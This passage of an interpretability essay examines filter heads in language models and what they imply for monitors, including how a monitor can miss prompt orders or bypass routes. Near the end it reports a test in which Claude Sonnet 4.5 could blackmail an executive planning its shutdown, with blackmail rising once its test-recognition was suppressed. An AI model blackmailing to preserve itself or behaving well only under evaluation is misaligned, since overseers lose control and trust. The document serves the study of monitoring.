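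The sum isn't a reliable "and" either. A very famous actor with the key $(5,0)$ gets a dot product of 10, while a minor actor who was briefly a mayor, with the key $(2,2)$, gets only 8. Between these two people, the famous actor gets 80% of the attention.

The failure on rhyme fits the similarity account well, because a request for a rhyme gives a head that compares meanings nothing to compare.

Most of the other evidence fits both accounts. Swapping two items' keys changes the model's choice regardless of whether the keys represent "is a fruit" or "is similar to fruit". The single direction per category that Lee and colleagues found in smaller models could also represent either one.

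The difference between a filter and a ranking may also be one of degree. If the toy head's key for a tomato is half as long as its key for a peach, then in a list of a peach, a tomato and a watch, the head gives them 88%, 11% and 1% of its attention. A yes-or-no filter that counts the tomato as a fruit would treat it the same as the peach. But if all fruits had nearly the same key, and it was far from the keys for everything else, the ranking would be almost indistinguishable from a filter. One could test this by checking whether typical members of a category get more attention than unusual ones.

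### Conditions that could decide the question

A crude similarity search should fail on a negated question such as "Which of these is not a fruit?", because the question is still about fruit. An attention head could succeed if earlier layers reversed the query. With the reversed query $(-2,0)$ and a list of three peaches and a watch, the toy head gives 96% of its attention to the watch. Sen Sharma and colleagues show attention patterns for negated questions that are evidence against a crude search, but they didn't transfer a negated predicate and score the result.

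A test of conjunction, such as a request for someone who is both an actor and a politician, should use lists like the one above, where a famous actor competes with a lesser-known person who fits both conditions. Otherwise a model could pass by adding its scores for the two conditions, without checking that both hold. They report no scored test of this kind.

**"One or the other, but not both"** is harder, because no single query can express it with the toy head's keys. If the query is $(a,b)$, the actor scores $3a$, the politician scores $3b$, the person who is both scores $3a+3b$, and the person who is neither scores $0$. For the actor to beat the person who is both, $b$ must be negative, but for the politician to beat the person who is neither, $b$ must be positive. The model could still answer correctly by using several heads, or keys with a separate entry for the combination. If it did,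 patching would show whether the filter heads' queries carry a condition that a simple sum cannot represent.

A prompt could define an arbitrary, invented category after the list, such as "A zorp is a peach, a lamp or a bus". The model's stored knowledge of a lamp can't include that it is a zorp, so a head that can compare items only by familiar meanings would have trouble picking out the zorps. Python's `filter` would work as usual.

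Thavarasa and Sukumar come closest to testing arbitrary rules, though they used one input at a time instead of a list. Their base prompt contained the rule about "dog" and "cat", eight examples and a number greater than 5. They copied the residual stream at the last token from two kinds of source prompt. One kind had the same rule but a number that made the condition false. The other had a number that made the condition true but swapped the rule's two answers.

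In layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the first patch always changed the answer and the second never did. These layers therefore seem to represent whether the condition is true, but not yet which word to output. From layer 23 onward, the patches carried over the answer word. Results were similar in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and in six languages.

In Gemma-3-4B, the result also held for other number thresholds, membership of the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and a rule about vowels. The vowel rule is the most relevant here because it depends on spelling, where filter heads seem to fail. The set is not entirely arbitrary, since its members are the primes below 10 and a model could recognise them as primes.

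These results make it more plausible that a model can check conditions that have nothing to do with meaning. But the patch appears to carry only the outcome of the check, "true" or "false", which is more like a match flag than a predicate, and it might instead carry the number itself. Thavarasa and Sukumar point to a test they didn't run, which would patch between prompts with different thresholds. For example, one could patch a 4 from a prompt about numbers greater than 3 into a prompt about numbers greater than 5. The model would still count it as a match if the patch carried "true", but not if it carried the number 4.

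### More than one explanation can fit

Better tests would narrow the possible explanations, but a finite set of experiments may never leave only one. According to Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit (the set of components that produces a behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Researchers therefore can't guarantee a unique explanation, whether they start with an algorithm and look for it in the model or find a circuit and then interpret it.

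Two algorithms can describe the same 79 heads: "keep the items that satisfy the predicate, then name the one that's left" and "rank the items by similarity, then name the best." They give the same answers whenever a list has exactly one clear match, as most of Sen Sharma and colleagues' lists do. The ambiguity hardly matters for predicting the model's answers on such lists, but it does matter for claiming that the model has the operation programmers call `filter`.

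Sun and Toneva propose a way to make some progress without settling on an explanation. They ask whether two models share an algorithm, whatever it is. By their definition, two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their test works like this:

1. Take models A and B and create a variant of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Check whether A's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of B, allowing for any linear transformation. Then do the same for B.
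3. Repeat with new variants. If each model is closer to its own variant only about half the time, the test can't tell A and B apart, and the score is near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Allowing for linear transformations matters because identical entries in two models need not mean the same thing. For instance, McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the internal coordinates of small models trained from different random starting points differed by what looked like a random rotation.

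Sun and Toneva first tried the test on deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, a task with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. The score was high for variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

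Another test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

This method could strengthen the claim that Llama and Gemma filter in the same way, which currently depends on both having heads that respond similarly to patching. But it requires knowing fairly well which components are irrelevant, which is difficult when self-repair can hide a component's role. A high score also wouldn't show whether the shared algorithm is a filter or a similarity search. One could build small transformers that carry out each procedure and check whether the method can tell them apart, as it did for sorting and counting.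 If it can, comparing them with Llama-70B might be informative, although nobody has validated the method across such a large difference in size.

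## What follows for interpreting and monitoring language models?

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried one practical use for a filter head, which is to sort objects into classes. Researchers usually do this with a trained probe, which needs labelled examples of each class. A filter head already computes a query for any class that a prompt asks about, so the researchers used those queries instead. They ran prompts that asked for an animal, a vehicle and so on, and saved the query of head 19 in layer 35 for each class. To classify an object, they multiplied its vector $h$ by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and chose the class whose query had the largest dot product with the result:

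$$\hat{y} = \underset{\text{class}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \left(q_{\text{class}} \cdot W_K h\right)$$

The test used 238 objects in 16 classes, where a random guess would be right about 6% of the time, and the reported performance was strong.

In a filtering prompt, the head compares one query with many keys, whereas the probe compares one key with many queries. A head can be good at the first and bad at the second. Suppose the toy head has a short query for "fruit" and a long one for "vehicle", and the peach's key has a small vehicle component. These are the dot products:

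| Query | Peach $(3,1)$ | Scooter $(0,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| "is a fruit", $(2,0)$ | 6 | 0 |
| "is a vehicle", $(0,8)$ | 8 | 24 |

Each query picks the right item, so the head filters perfectly. But the peach scores higher with the vehicle query than with the fruit query, so the probe would classify it as a vehicle. Scaling all queries to the same length would fix this example. The probe also assigns one of the 16 classes even to an object that belongs to none of them.

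Accurate classification shows that $h$ contains the information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction among its principles for inferring mechanisms. It cites research on human vision in which scientists could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. The filter-head probe has an advantage here, because patching has shown that this head's queries affect the model's choices. That evidence applies to the vectors the head normally reads, those entering layer 35. Applying the key matrix to a vector from layer 10 shows only what the head would find if it could read that layer.

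### Picking out false statements

Sen Sharma and colleagues also suggest using filter heads to find false statements in a text. On their project page, they describe adding a question at the end about which statements are false, then looking at the heads' attention from the last token. One text includes the false statement that Carl Sagan won a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*, and another that Christopher Nolan directed *E.T.* The attention fell on the last tokens of the false sentences, which makes sense because the model can't determine whether a sentence is false until it has processed the whole sentence. They did the same for negative sentences in reviews. For both uses they show only a few example attention patterns, so the success rate is unknown.

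The first use is labeled a "lie detector", but the model isn't lying in these examples. Someone else wrote the text, and the prompt asks the model to find the errors. The attention therefore shows roughly what the model is about to answer, which a user could learn by reading the answer. A detector would be more valuable if it still worked when the answer was wrong. To test this, one could train a model to call false statements true and check whether the heads' attention still fell on the false ones.

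### A monitor that covers only one route

Suppose a company uses a model to choose applicants from lists and wants an alarm to go off if the model selects them by nationality. A developer writes test prompts that put the question after the list, and saves the filter heads' queries for each nationality. The alarm goes off when the query at the last token is close enough to one of the saved queries.

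The toy head shows how a monitor could fail. Suppose the second entry of a query stands for a forbidden nationality and the third for "has a match flag". As in the earlier example, the query might be $(0,2,0)$ when the question comes last and $(0,1,2)$ when it comes first. A monitor that requires the second entry to exceed 1.5 would catch the first case and miss the second. The model could select by nationality equally well in both cases, so no one could tell from its answers that the monitor had stopped working.

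Testing the monitor only on question-last prompts would hide the problem. For example, it might catch 95% of violations when the question comes last and 30% when it comes first. The developer would measure 95%. But applications often put their standing instructions at the top, before any documents or lists. If 80% of real prompts did so, the monitor would catch

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.43,$$

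or 43% of violations.

These rates are invented. The low causality scores for queries from question-before prompts can't be used to estimate real ones, because they measure whether a query can change an answer, and a monitor only has to detect the predicate. In the toy example, the forbidden entry drops from 2 to 1, so a lower threshold would catch both cases. A developer who calibrated the monitor on prompts in both orders might lose little accuracy.

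Preventing the selection would be harder than detecting it. If the question comes after the list of applicants, a safeguard could remove the criterion by replacing the filter heads' queries with neutral ones. If the question comes first, the applicants' vectors could already contain flags marking which applicants match, and the model could still use them, so the safeguard would have to change those vectors too.

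Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that suggests how to look for such backup routes. Both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the delay ended. The halves could therefore partly compensate for each other, which silencing only one could not have shown. A developer could similarly block the queries, then the flags, then both, and measure how often the model still selected by nationality.

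A simpler precaution is to put known violations into every kind of prompt the application uses and check whether the alarm goes off. This would reveal a gap even if nobody understood its cause.

### Stating the scope of a claim

The monitor fails because its developer reads "these heads carry the predicate" as a claim about all prompts. Several proposals from 2026 would make such misreadings less likely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that researchers specify the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a method measures. The score of 0.863 measures how often averaged queries redirect the model's choice when moved between prompts that the model answers correctly, all of them in English, about objects and with the question last. It does not mean that the model uses filter heads 86% of the time.

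The paper also uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to find claims that go beyond their evidence. The hierarchy separates what one can learn by observing, by intervening, and by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. By this standard, the attention patterns for false statements are observations, so they can't establish that the heads cause the model to identify a statement as false.

*Position* (2026) goes further and would require researchers to state in a paper's abstract whether they are making a causal claim. They would also have to list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong. For the filter heads, one such assumption is that patching acts through a route the model normally uses. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by switching the heads off.

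For a claim about a general operation, the assumptions are only part of what a reader needs. The claim should also specify its scope:

| Aspect | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Predicates | Which conditions the researchers tried, including those that failed |
| Format | How they laid out the source and destination prompts |
| Order | Whether the question came before or after the list |
| Languages | Which languages they used, and whether they checked the language of the answer |
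| Tasks | What the model had to do with the selected items |
| Models | Which models they tested, and whether they searched for the components again in each |
| What transferred | Whether the same components mattered, or a copied representation worked |

The language result for Gemma-27B could then read: "When the question came last and asked about object types, copying queries within and between five languages gave the matching item the highest score in the list in 76% to 85% of pairs." This is a narrower claim than "the predicate is independent of language", but it lets someone who plans to ask about nationality in Thai, with the question first, see that the experiment covered neither nationality nor that order.

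### From one model to another

Comparing the models in the table is also difficult because two models can have "the same" mechanism in several senses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. They could perform the same function, occupy similar positions, emerge at similar points in training, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights or activations. Trott regards a shared function as the minimum and the other four as ways to make the comparison more informative.

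The main evidence for filter heads in four models concerns what the heads do. Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't study when the heads form. Doing so would require saved versions of a model from different points in training. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, for such research.

His own case study uses a much simpler kind of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. He measured this attention in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each that differed only in their random seed. In all four sizes, the heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly,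 so these correlations are less surprising than they look.

The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, even though the architecture and training data were the same. If filter heads vary in the same way, a monitor tied to head 19 of layer 35 in Llama-70B might not work if Meta retrained the model from scratch. The developer would then have to repeat the search.

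Trott considers the objection that interpretability only needs to describe individual models, and replies that the field seems to aim for more general findings. For the company with the applicant lists, the objection is largely right, because it can monitor its own model without knowing whether other models work the same way. But it does need results that hold across prompts, which Trott mentions only as a possible further dimension.

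### Larger models and written reasoning

Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in four models from 2024 with about 8 to 70 billion parameters. They could replace the models' queries because the weights are available for anyone to download. Companies usually don't release the weights of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't run the same experiment on them. The findings in open models justify looking for filter heads in a larger transformer, but we can't infer from them how many it would have or how much it would rely on them.

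Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, complicate monitoring. Asked for the fruit in a list, such a model might first write that the bus is a vehicle and the peach is a fruit. The last token could then copy "Peach" from the reasoning without forming an "is a fruit" query. The filter heads might have been active several sentences earlier, and a monitor that read only the last token's query would miss this.

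Researchers could test whether written reasoning settles a model's choice by patching the query at the last token, both when the model answers immediately and after it has written its reasoning. If the patch transferred the selection criterion only when the model answered immediately, the written steps would have settled the choice. A person could then find the criterion in the reasoning, if the text reflected how the model actually chose.

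### Representations that many tasks can use

Research on Anthropic's Claude models provides some evidence about larger systems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that many different computations can use. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when a "global workspace" makes it available to many brain processes. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

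They found candidates with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For layer $\ell$, it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves the effects that don't depend on a particular context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream that generally makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The *J-space* consists of combinations of a few of these directions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't restricted to Claude.

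To test whether different computations can use the same vector, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model then answered each question for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

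This result complements the findings on filter heads but doesn't confirm them, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't transfer a predicate from one list to another. In programming terms, they kept the function and replaced its argument, as if changing `capital("France")` to `capital("China")`, whereas copying a filter head's query replaces the condition and keeps the list. Their result suggests that several operations can read the same representation of a country, which a general filter would also need to do.

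List selection might not depend on the J-space. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers and tested the model on 14 tasks. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero, while accuracy on odd-one-out and multiple-choice tasks barely changed. The procedure spared words that the model was about to say, so it may have left the selected item in place. Still, a monitor that read only the J-space might miss filtering.

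Removing the directions hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This is consistent with the concern about monitoring reasoning models at a single token.

A J-space reading can be misleading. In one experiment, researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the J-space about as often in both cases, so its presence didn't show that the model was using it to continue the passage.

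The second experiment used texts with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a text, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number for the line length appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length, the number appeared there, and changing it changed the model's answer. A monitor that read only the J-space would have missed the line length while the model was using it to continue the text.

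In Sonnet 4.5, a large production model, a question placed first can also change what the later text's vectors contain. In one example, asking for the part of speech of the next word made "adjective" appear in the J-space at three tokens of the passage. When the question asked for the next word itself, "adjective" did not appear there, although the model answered with an adjective. This example did not test for match flags.

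An incomplete monitor can still reveal what the output doesn't. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model responded. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's apparent recognition of the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour.

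Gurnee and colleagues still don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass the J-space, and they can't yet predict which tasks will use it. For list filtering, developers at least have reason to expect that the route depends on whether the question comes before or after the list, which gives them a specific case to test.
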